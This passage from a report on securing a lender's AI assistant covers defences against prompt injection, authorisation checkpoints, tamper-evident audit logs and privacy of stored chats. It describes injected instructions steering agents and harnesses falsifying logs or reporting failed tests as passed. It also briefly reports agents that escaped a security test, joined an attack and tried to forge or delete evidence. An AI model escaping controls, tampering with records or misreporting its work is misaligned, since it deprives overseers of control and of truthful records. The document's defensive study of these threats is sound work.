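CaMeL therefore also attaches a record to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the record lists where the value came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, a short piece of code checks the records of the data involved and returns "allow" or "deny". The lender could set a rule to accept an e-mail address from an outsider's message only if it is also in the supplier register.

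FIDES, a system from Microsoft, works in a similar way. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it combines labels when the assistant merges two documents. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read a budget. Only people who may read both may read a summary of the two:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}

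A summary of two documents is untrusted if an outsider could write to either one, because that person could have influenced the summary.

FIDES then applies two rules. It allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if untrusted text has influenced neither the decision to take it nor its details. It allows data to be sent only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. In the example, the assistant could e-mail the summary to Ben but not to Ana. Firms can relax the first rule for particular details, for instance by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient field.

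Labels alone would make an agent nearly useless for some jobs, because everything it did after reading one untrusted message would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a name such as "e-mail 1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the plan depends on something in the text, a separate model without tools can read it and answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer about whether an e-mail asks for a meeting is too short to carry a hostile instruction, so a firm may decide to trust it.

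Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. Using GPT-4o, an agent without protection carried out the attacker's wishes 152 times. With FIDES and its rules switched on, this never happened. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | No protection | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
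| E-mail, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The rules are meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks required the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection makes an agent do. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o, now an old model, mixed up the stored names. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

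The system blocked every attack only because the data was labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A real firm can't do this because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. The software that tracks the labels may also have gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted text indirectly determined it. If the labels and software are correct, the guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, which no filter can offer.

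### Checking authorisation outside the agent

The broker between the lender's assistant and its tools already checks what the employee may do. It can also limit how the assistant uses each tool, for example by allowing e-mail only to staff and registered suppliers, and no more than 20 messages an hour. These limits don't depend on detecting hostile text.

Kodathala built such a checkpoint and ran it on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change the rules. It uses a signature to confirm which user sent the latest message, then checks the proposed action against that user's role and against limits on recipients, web addresses and files. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the checkpoint blocked all seven actions that the agents attempted for the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment, to a recipient the user had never paid before. A simpler defence, which marks untrusted text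 so the model can recognise it, let two attacks through. Each check took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The test was small, and Kodathala was evaluating his own system, but the mechanism is ordinary access control, which businesses have used for decades.

The protection applies only to actions that go through the checkpoint. In Kodathala's tests, agents that still had built-in tools used those and never contacted the checkpoint, so the lender has to switch such tools off and block the assistant's other routes to the network.

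A checkpoint also can't stop an injected instruction from using permissions the employee has. If a finance manager may pay any registered supplier, a hostile invoice could make her assistant pay the wrong one, and the checkpoint would allow it. FIDES would block the payment because the instruction came from untrusted text. For most of the assistant's work, the task permissions and the broker's limits are enough, and they are much easier to introduce than CaMeL or FIDES. The lender should consider these more complex systems for tasks that regularly need all three ingredients and happen too often for a person to approve each one.

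### Human approval

Asking an employee to confirm an action keeps the assistant most useful, since it can prepare anything and the employee can allow unusual but legitimate requests. Confirmation also leaves a record of who approved what, but it doesn't guarantee that they reviewed the action before approving it.

Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading them. If an employee receives 20 requests a day and one in 5,000 is hostile, she will see a hostile request about once every 250 working days. By then she will have seen thousands of harmless ones and is unlikely to be reading carefully. An attacker can also make the request look routine.

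The lender should therefore reserve approval for cases that its rules can't settle, such as a first e-mail to a new supplier, and let the rules allow or block everything else. Each request should include the reason a person needs to decide, such as that the recipient's address came from an outside e-mail. Approval wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot's chat window loaded the image automatically and no one had thought of loading an image as an action to approve.

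### Rules that an auditor can read

Suppose the assistant tries to e-mail part of a personnel file to a supplier. If the model refuses because of its training, the lender learns only that it refused this time. If a rule blocks the e-mail, the broker can record the rule, the recipient, the source document and who is allowed to read it. A security team can use that entry to find the hostile PDF, and an auditor can check whether the same rule applied to every other message that day. Neither needs access to the model's weights, and the entry need not include the text of the file.

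Explicit rules are also safer to disclose than filters. An attacker who knows how a filter scores text can reword a message until it passes, but knowing that the assistant may write only to registered suppliers doesn't get him onto the register. The lender can therefore show the rule to anyone who asks, but should keep the register confidential, because an attacker who knew which suppliers were on it could try to break into one of their mailboxes.

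## Recording what the system did and proving the record is intact

Investigators need at least as much detail about the actions the broker allowed as about those it blocked, because the allowed ones can do damage. They also need to know whether anyone changed the record afterwards and whether any of it is missing.

### What one record must contain

Suppose Priya in purchasing asks the assistant to compare an offer from Nordvik, a supplier, with the current contract and to reply. The assistant proposes an e-mail to an address it found in the offer. That address isn't in the supplier register, so the broker holds the message. Priya enters the registered address instead and approves the e-mail. The lender could record all this in six entries that share a request number:

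| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Time and user | 1 December 2026, 10:14:07; Priya, purchasing |
| | Request | Compare Nordvik's offer with our contract and reply |
| | Model and system prompt | Exact model version; prompt 41, hash 7c1e… |
| 2. Search | Documents retrieved | Offer (from outside), hash 90ab…; contract (internal), hash d25f… |
| 3. Proposal | Tool call with its arguments | Send e-mail to sales@nordvik.example, text hash 3e88… |
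| 4. Decision | Authorisation decision | Held under rule 12: recipient not in supplier register |
| | Human override | Priya changed the recipient to orders@nordvik.example and approved at 10:15:52 |
| 5. Action | What ran, and the result | Sent to orders@nordvik.example; mail server accepted it at 10:15:53 |
| 6. Answer | Output | I have sent the reply to Nordvik's registered address |

The hashes stand for longer texts, which the lender stores separately.

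Leaving out a field can make an incident impossible to reconstruct. If entry 3 contained only "send e-mail", nobody could tell that the assistant had picked an address from an outsider's document. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds this gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's seven minimum fields for agents' audit records include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. The document hashes matter because an attacker could replace a hostile PDF with a harmless one of the same name before investigators look. Without separate entries for the proposed and the final action, investigators would think the assistant had chosen the right address itself.

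Fixed fields also make the record easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, planted a prompt injection in a simulated agent's log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of a named field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so a real investigation would be messier. They chose not to record the model's reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid it by contract. That reasoning may also be unreliable.

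The scoring system needs a shorter record with the application number, input values, model hash, score, reasons and any change by a loan officer. Developers often record less than an auditor would want. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, and found that developers commonly logged performance but not measures of fairness, explanation or privacy, such as the ε of a differentially private training run.

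### What the rules ask for

ETSI provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions to support security compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. The requirement covers both of the lender's systems but doesn't specify which fields to log. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't specify them for the scoring system either.

An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually give more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. According to Zhao, it was still there in September, and ISO appears not to have published it since. *EU AI Act* (VDE, 2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises an earlier draft, in which routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention all trigger logging. Entries include times, component identifiers,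 error details and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format. The European logging draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970, so the lender may need to read both.

For field names, the lender can use the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool arguments, tool results and output. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, which can differ because a supplier can direct requests for a general name such as "gpt-4" to different dated versions. The list has no field for an authorisation decision or a human override, so the lender has to add its own. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the conventions as still in development, so the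 names may change.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An administrator who helped cause an incident could edit an ordinary log to hide it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, i is the entry's number, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The recorder stores h(i) next to entry i.

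If someone changes the recipient in entry 500, anyone who recalculates h(500) will get a different result from the stored one. If the culprit also replaces the stored h(500), h(501) no longer matches, because the recorder calculated it from the old h(500). Replacing h(501) causes the same mismatch at h(502), and so on through the later entries. Deleting an entry or swapping two also breaks the chain.

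The recorder must write the same entry the same way every time. If one program writes an amount as 1000 and another as 1000.00, the hashes differ and an auditor may suspect tampering where there was none.

A serious weakness of the chain is that whoever controls the whole log can recalculate every hash. With 2,000 employees, 20 requests each a day and six entries per request, the assistant produces 240,000 entries a day, or 43.2 million in 180 days. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 microseconds to write and chain an entry on an ordinary computer. At that speed, an administrator could rewrite all 180 days in about 35 minutes, and the new chain would pass every check.

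The lender can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control. Suppose it sends h(1,000,000) to its outside auditor on Monday evening. If the administrator rewrites entry 500 on Tuesday, the new chain produces an h(1,000,000) that doesn't match the auditor's copy. The administrator can still rewrite entries made after the last hash was sent and go undetected, but sending one every hour limits that to an hour's entries.

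Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tamper detection by altering a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the newest entry because no later entry contained its hash. Sealing entries in batches exposed those changes too. An operator can also fork the log by keeping two versions, each with a valid chain, and showing them to different people. Only hashes kept outside the log exposed forks, and they exposed all of them.

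No form of chaining protects entries written after an intruder takes over the recorder, because the intruder can make it write false entries with valid hashes.

### Proving one entry with 26 hashes

If a regulator asked for a single entry from the first day, the lender could prove that it belongs to the chain that produced the latest lodged hash only by handing over every later entry too. That would be slow and would expose millions of other requests.

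A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, there are eight hashes at the bottom, then four, then two, then the root. To prove that entry 3 is present, the lender supplies the entry and three hashes:

1. the hash of entry 4, which the regulator combines with the hash of entry 3
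2. the hash covering entries 1 and 2
3. the hash covering entries 5 to 8

If the final result equals the root that the lender lodged earlier, entry 3 was in the log and hasn't changed.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A tree of 43.2 million entries needs at most 26 hashes, since 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million and 2²⁶ about 67.1 million. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the proof is at most 832 bytes. Zhang (2026) built such a log for AI agents in *Right to History* and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries, as the formula predicts.

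The regulator sees only one entry. Someone could still use a neighbouring entry's hash to confirm a guess about its contents, so each entry should include a random number that makes guessing impractical.

A similarly short proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's log unchanged. Transparency logs use both kinds of proof. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, is a public record of the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. The lender's entries are confidential, so it would share only the roots. Its auditor and regulator should occasionally compare the roots they receive, because a difference would reveal a fork.

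The tree needs outside hashes as much as the chain does. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the recorder, change the stored entries and build a new tree.

### What it costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost by adding one layer at a time, using 10,000 simulated entries. The table shows totals per entry:

| Version | Median time (microseconds) | Storage (bytes) |
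|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 20.3 | 272 |
| With structured fields | 6.0 | 476 |
| With a hash chain as well | 48.2 | 477 |
| With a Merkle tree as well | 48.8 | 512 |
| With hashes prepared for a blockchain as well | 47.6 | 512 |

The complete version took 27 microseconds longer than the ordinary log and used 240 more bytes. Most of the extra storage came from the richer fields, and the chain and tree added only 36 bytes. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the program signed a message for the blockchain after every hundredth entry. A business could sign these messages in the background.

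At the lender's volume, the extra work takes less than seven seconds of computing time a day, and the 180-day log grows from about 12 to 22 gigabytes. These figures come from a prototype with short, artificial entries. Storing full prompts and retrieved passages would take far more space, but the lender would need that space with or without a hash chain. The added computing time and storage are therefore poor reasons to leave a log unprotected.

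### Independent timestamps and blockchains

A simple way for the lender to lodge its latest hash is to send it to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The signed reply is evidence that the log existed in that form by that time. The authority never sees the log entries.

A timestamp alone doesn't prevent a fork, because the authority signs any hash it receives. The lender could keep two logs, have both timestamped every hour and later produce whichever looks better. To prevent this, someone outside the lender, such as its auditor or the operator of a transparency log, has to keep a single ordered list of the lender's hashes.

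A blockchain is another such list, which many computers maintain so that no single party controls it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, if a recorder submits two different hashes for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. A blockchain's main advantage over an auditor or a timestamping authority is that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust.

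Few businesses need a blockchain for their internal records. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. They add that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They compared these options only on paper, so their experiment shows that a blockchain works but not whether it works better than the alternatives.

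The price of storing hashes depends heavily on the network. Storing one hash for every 100 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. For the lender's 43.2 million entries, that comes to about $1,000 on the low-cost network and $3 million on Ethereum. Storing hashes less often would reduce both figures.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) argues for blockchains but notes that other methods can provide similar evidence if their operators are trustworthy. It also warns that recording a hash doesn't prove that an entry is true or that the recorder captured everything. The lender already has a regulator and an outside auditor, and sending the auditor a timestamped hash every hour would give the lender almost everything a blockchain offers.

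### Events that never reached the log

Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries, and completeness means that every event has an entry. A hash chain protects only integrity. If the assistant's software sends an e-mail without writing an entry, the next recorded event gets the next number and the chain remains valid.

Suppose the lender states that an employee approved every e-mail the assistant sent outside the company in March. The assistant may have sent 300 such e-mails, all approved, or it may have sent 301, with its software leaving the one unapproved e-mail out of the log. The log and its valid hashes would be the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell which happened. Zhao proves that no method can confirm such a claim from records written entirely by the party under audit. Refuting the claim is easier, since one unapproved e-mail is enough.

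Zhao supports the argument with an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026). The study examined the harness, the software that runs an agent, passes its requests to tools and usually writes its log. The researchers gave the coding tool aider a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a second log, which the researchers kept outside the harness, exposed every falsehood.

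The researchers knew what they had falsified in those runs, so this was an easy test for the outside log. The chain's failure is more informative because its design would cause the same failure with any false entry the harness wrote itself.

Such gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from rejected replies in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. They also inspected 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

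Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. The AI reader that best distinguished altered from clean records caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. People did worse, catching 37% and wrongly flagging 10% by majority vote among three readers.

### Where the recorder must sit

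The outside log in *Hearsay* worked because it recorded activity at two points the harness couldn't avoid. A proxy copied everything that passed between the harness and the model, and a separate program recorded which processes ran and which files changed. A comparison program then checked the harness's own log against this outside log. Items missing from the harness's log were omissions, and items found only there were false or altered.

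In the most realistic test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test with less settled rules, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences. A business should expect to spend time adjusting its own rules in a similar way.

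Recording only the traffic with the model would not have been enough. In one experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, and the same false result appeared in both the harness's log and the copy of the model's traffic. The record of processes showed that the test had failed, and it exposed the false report in all 11 runs with a failed test. The lender's assistant could fail in a similar way by reporting that it had sent an e-mail that the mail server had rejected.

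An agent may also tamper with its own records. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security test. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in transcripts.

The recorder must therefore sit outside the assistant, on a machine that the assistant and its administrators can't change. The lender needs to record at four points:

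- the connection to the language model, for requests and replies
- the document store, for searches and the passages they returned
- the broker, for proposed tool calls, authorisation decisions and human approvals
- the mail and ticketing systems, for what actually happened

Each of these should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The FDPIC, the Swiss data protection commissioner, says that Swiss rules already require federal bodies to keep their logs of personal data processing separate from the system that processes the data. As with the broker, the lender must block any route around the recorder. In the *Hearsay* runs with fixed rules, the network let the harness reach the outside world only through the recording proxy.

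The broker should record Priya's approval. The chat window is part of the assistant, so it could record a click that never happened. The broker's entry should include the exact recipient and the hash of the text she approved. Otherwise, the assistant could get her approval for one e-mail and send another.

Every night, a program can match the broker's entries against the mail server's. If the server delivered four e-mails from the assistant's account and the broker recorded three, an e-mail bypassed the broker, an entry got lost, or a person used the same account. Giving the assistant an account that no employee shares rules out the last explanation. If the mail server's log for that night is missing, the lender should report that it can't tell whether the record is complete, rather than assume that nothing happened.

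The lender must also decide what happens when the recorder stops working. The assistant can keep answering simple questions while the recorder's entries wait in a queue. But the assistant should not send e-mail or open tickets until the recorder works again, because otherwise an attacker who could switch off the recorder could act without leaving a trace.

The supplier that runs the language model can provide one more check. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model supplier's own copies of 708 requests and replies, and every one matched their outside log exactly. This check protects against a dishonest operator of the recorder, who can't alter the supplier's copies. But it works only if the supplier keeps the lender's prompts, including any confidential passages. For most of the assistant's work, the lender would do better to rely on the hashes its auditor holds and have the supplier delete the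 prompts.

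## Keeping the records from becoming the leak

If an investigator can reconstruct Priya's e-mail to Nordvik from the assistant's log, so can anyone who steals the log. The log may be more sensitive than the document store, because it gathers passages from personnel files, contracts and board papers in one place, without the permissions that protected the originals. It also contains employees' questions, which may reveal an illness or a plan to resign. Deleting a contract from the document store doesn't remove the paragraphs quoted from it in the log.

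### Two open log stores

In January 2025, the security firm Wiz examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone could query without a password. One table held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Visitors had full control of the database, so an attacker could have read or altered the logs. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

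The Sears Home Services databases had no password. Fowler (2026), in *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, reported that they also lacked encryption and held records from 2024 to 2026. Security Magazine's *3.7M Records Exposed, Many Belonging to Sears Home Services* (2026) adds that recording continued when customers failed to end a call, so the files could include conversations nobody meant to record. If the company had deleted its records after a month, the same mistake would have exposed far fewer customers.

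### A court order to keep deleted chats

Outsiders can also obtain stored records through a court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. The Times and other publishers wanted users' chats as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

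According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered chats that users had deleted and requests from businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect businesses with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stored their requests. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September. OpenAI still had to preserve what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

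The publishers also asked for copies of 120 million chats and provisionally accepted a sample of 20 million, with personal details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce all of them. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, rejecting OpenAI's objection that it would invade users' privacy. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

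In a motion filed in July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of chats after the Times sued, and of continuing to delete some after the May order. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million chats in its defence. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, and OpenAI has since relied on the sample. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, or about one in 830,000 chats. Judge Stein has yet to decide whether the training was lawful. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

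The lender should expect the same of its own logs and its suppliers' logs. A court can override a supplier's promise to delete prompts after 30 days, but the supplier can't hand over prompts it never stored.

### What to store in full, as a hash or not at all

The lender should therefore decide field by field what enters the log:

| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time, model version, rule applied, decision | Readable text | Investigators search these fields, and they contain little personal data |
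| E-mail recipient, or an applicant's income | Encrypted text | A hash wouldn't show which address the assistant chose or which income the model scored |
| Retrieved documents | Document number and hash | The text is already in the document store |
| Employee's request and the answer | Encrypted text, for a short time | Investigators may need the wording, but it often contains personal details |
| Passwords and digital keys | Nothing | The name of the key is enough to show which one the broker used |

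A hash can confirm that a document is the one the assistant read, but it can't be used to recover the document. If an employee deletes Nordvik's offer, investigators can no longer find out what instructions it contained for the assistant. So the document store must keep old versions for as long as investigators may need them.

### Redaction before storage

Redaction means removing personal details from text. A filter can search for patterns such as account numbers and use a language model to recognise names. The filter has to run before the recorder hashes the entry. If the lender redacts the entry later, its hash no longer matches, and an auditor can't distinguish the redaction from tampering.

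Suppose 5% of the assistant's 43.2 million entries over 180 days contain personal data, and the filter catches 99% of those entries:

43,200,000 × 0.05 = 2,160,000 entries with personal data

2,160,000 × 0.01 = 21,600 entries that slip through

That is 120 a day. The result is worse if "99%" refers to individual details instead of whole entries. An entry with five details would then have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of keeping at least one, assuming the filter's misses are independent. If every affected entry had five details, about 106,000 entries would still contain personal data.

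Filters also remove harmless text. If this one damaged 1% of the entries without personal data, about 410,000 entries would lose something an investigator might need. In an extreme case, OpenAI's first delivery of the 20 million chats contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Judge Wang put this at over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. The News Plaintiffs complain that this version is hard to search because it still hides their names and web addresses.

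Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Customer 17", does less damage because an investigator can still see which entries concern the same person. But the remaining text may still identify the customer, for instance if it mentions the only branch manager in Leeds on sick leave. The lender should therefore treat redacted logs as confidential too.

### Separate keys

Encryption protects the details the filter misses. If DeepSeek had encrypted its chats and kept the keys on another machine, visitors to the open database would have found only unreadable data.

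Kodathala's checkpoint for agents, aiAuthZ, encrypts messages, tool arguments and results under one master key, so anyone who steals that key can read them all. The lender could instead use a separate random 32-byte key for each borrower. Keys for 400,000 borrowers would take up only 12.8 megabytes.

Using a separate key for each person works well for credit scoring, because most entries concern one applicant, but it is awkward for the assistant. Suppose an answer mentions two customers, Ana and Ben. If either customer's key can open the entry, destroying Ana's key leaves her data readable with Ben's. If both keys are needed, destroying Ana's also makes Ben's data unreadable. For the assistant, the lender could instead use a new key for each department every day and delete the text soon afterwards. A supplier that runs one assistant for several lenders needs at least a separate key for each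 lender.

### Who may read the text

Most people who use logs don't need the encrypted text. A technician investigating slow answers needs times and error codes, and a manager counting blocked e-mails needs only the decisions. A security investigator who needs the text should have to request particular entries, give a case number and get a colleague's approval. A separate key service can then decrypt those entries without giving the investigator the key.

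The key service should record who read which entry, when and for which case, in a log that the investigators can't change. This second log must not contain the entries' text, or it would become another copy to protect. Someone outside the security team should review it regularly and question, for example, an investigator who opened 500 entries for a case about one e-mail.

An outside auditor may want to decrypt entries independently. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design allows this by deriving a key for each batch of entries from a master secret, and a key for each entry from its batch key. An auditor given the keys for three entries can read those three and check them against the log's hashes, but can't work out any other key. The researchers warn that this protection fails if the auditor obtains the batch key, for instance through a subpoena. Batches in their main tests held 100 entries,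 so disclosing one batch key would expose all 100.

### How long the law requires and allows

The AI Act will require the lender to keep the scoring system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 19 imposes this duty on providers and Article 26 on deployers, for logs under their control. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the lender to limit personal data to what it needs for its purpose and to keep the data no longer than necessary. It also gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases.

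Suppose a rejected applicant asks the lender to erase her data after two months. The AI Act seems to require the lender to keep her log entries for another four months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). The GDPR exempts from erasure any data that a firm needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. Each law therefore allows for the other, but neither specifies which fields the lender may keep.

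The most defensible answer is to keep only the data that serves the logs' purpose. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For that, the lender needs the applicant's input values, score, reasons and model version, but probably not her name or a scan of her payslip. It can keep the scoring data under a code number, erase the rest and tell her why. She may also benefit from the remaining record, because she would need it to challenge the rejection.

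The six-month minimum doesn't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Until then, the lender can't cite it as a legal obligation when refusing to erase data, and needs another ground. Financial rules may provide one, since the Act requires financial institutions to keep these logs as part of the documentation they must already keep under financial services law. Those rules may also require a longer retention period. After any minimum period has passed, the lender still needs a reason to keep personal data.

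The staff assistant is not high-risk, so the Act sets no minimum retention period for its logs. The lender could delete requests and answers after 30 days and keep the decisions for 180. It would hold the text of 7.2 million entries at any time instead of 43.2 million, and the number containing personal data that the filter missed would fall from 21,600 to 3,600. If the lender kept the text for 180 days, the filter would have to catch 99.83% instead of 99% to achieve the same reduction. But with the shorter period, nobody could read what an employee asked 40 days ago. Keeping the decisions for longer is still worthwhile because attackers may act months after a leak, as the LiteLLM attacker did with a key that had leaked about five months earlier.

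A lender has to stop deleting relevant records when a lawsuit begins or seems likely, so it needs a way to exempt selected entries from its deletion schedule. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the chats that referred to the publishers' content. The publishers dispute this, but the order that followed covered all chats. A lender that can isolate one applicant's records has a better argument for a narrow order.

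### Erasing text without breaking the hash chain

Deleting an entry breaks an ordinary hash chain. To avoid this, the recorder can hash the sensitive text separately and put only the result, d(i), into the chain:

d(i) = H(r(i), text i)

h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, readable fields i, d(i))

H is the hash function, i is the entry's number and r(i) is a random number. When the lender erases the text, d(i) remains, so an auditor can still recalculate every h(i). The auditor can confirm that the assistant sent an e-mail under rule 12 at 10:15, but can no longer read the message.

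aiAuthZ keeps its log verifiable in much the same way. As Kodathala describes it, a program clears the encrypted text from entries that have passed their retention period, marks them as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. It never deletes a row. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying the key. aiAuthZ doesn't destroy its master key, because it needs that key to read everything else. Anyone with the master key can therefore still read a backup made before the program cleared the text.

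Destroying a borrower's own key solves this problem because it makes every encrypted copy of her data unreadable at once, including copies on backup tapes that nobody can edit. But the lender must not be able to recalculate the key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, deleting only an entry's key is not enough, because the lender can recalculate it from the batch key, and the batch key from the master secret. The lender would have to destroy or replace both of those too. Independent random keys avoid this problem because none of them can be calculated from another key.

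The lender can combine both methods by clearing the text from the live database and destroying the key to deal with the backups.

### What can survive erasure

Backups of the keys can undo the erasure. If the lender destroys a borrower's key on Monday but has a copy of the key store from Sunday, it can still recover her data. But without any copies, a failed disk could make every borrower's records unreadable. The lender could run the key store on two machines and delete each backup after 14 days, so each erasure becomes final two weeks after the request. It also has to find text that someone decrypted earlier, such as an extract in an investigator's report.

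Hashes of guessable data are another weakness. If the log contains a plain hash of an applicant's monthly income, and incomes are whole numbers of euros up to 20,000, an attacker can hash all 20,001 possibilities and find the match almost instantly. A phone number with nine unknown digits has a billion possibilities, which a modern graphics card can try in about a second. The random number r(i) prevents this if it is long enough, for example 128 bits, and the lender destroys it along with the text. It therefore belongs inside the encrypted text. If it were stored next to the hash, the attacker could include it in every guess.

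The unencrypted fields also remain after erasure. If an entry still shows that applicant 20417 used the form for customers in financial difficulty on 3 April, and another file links that number to her name, the lender has not erased the most sensitive fact about her. Both the applicant number and the type of form belong in the encrypted part.

Lawyers disagree about whether data count as erased when only encrypted copies remain and the key has been deleted. Some argue that they do, because the GDPR protects information about identifiable people and takes into account the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. If every copy of the key is gone, nobody has such means. Others argue that the data still exist, and that a forgotten copy of the key or a future weakness in the encryption could make them readable again. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted in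 its 2018 guidance on blockchains that making encrypted data inaccessible comes closer to the effects of erasure, but left open whether it is equivalent.

Kodathala writes that erasure and an unbroken audit history can "coexist". Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious and say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining fields can be linked to a person. The lender should therefore delete the encrypted text wherever it can, rely on key destruction only for backups it can't edit, and set an expiry date for those backups.

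## Explaining decisions without giving away the model or personal data

The lender can keep the reasons for a rejection encrypted in its log, but the rejected applicant has to be able to read them. She may post them online, and a fraudster may apply for a loan just to see what reasons the lender gives. How much the reasons reveal about the model or personal data depends largely on the form of the explanation and on what the reader already knows.

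### What a lender can return

Suppose Marta, who earns €34,000 a year, applies for a loan and the scoring model rejects her. The lender could explain the decision in any of these forms:

| Explanation | What Marta reads | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
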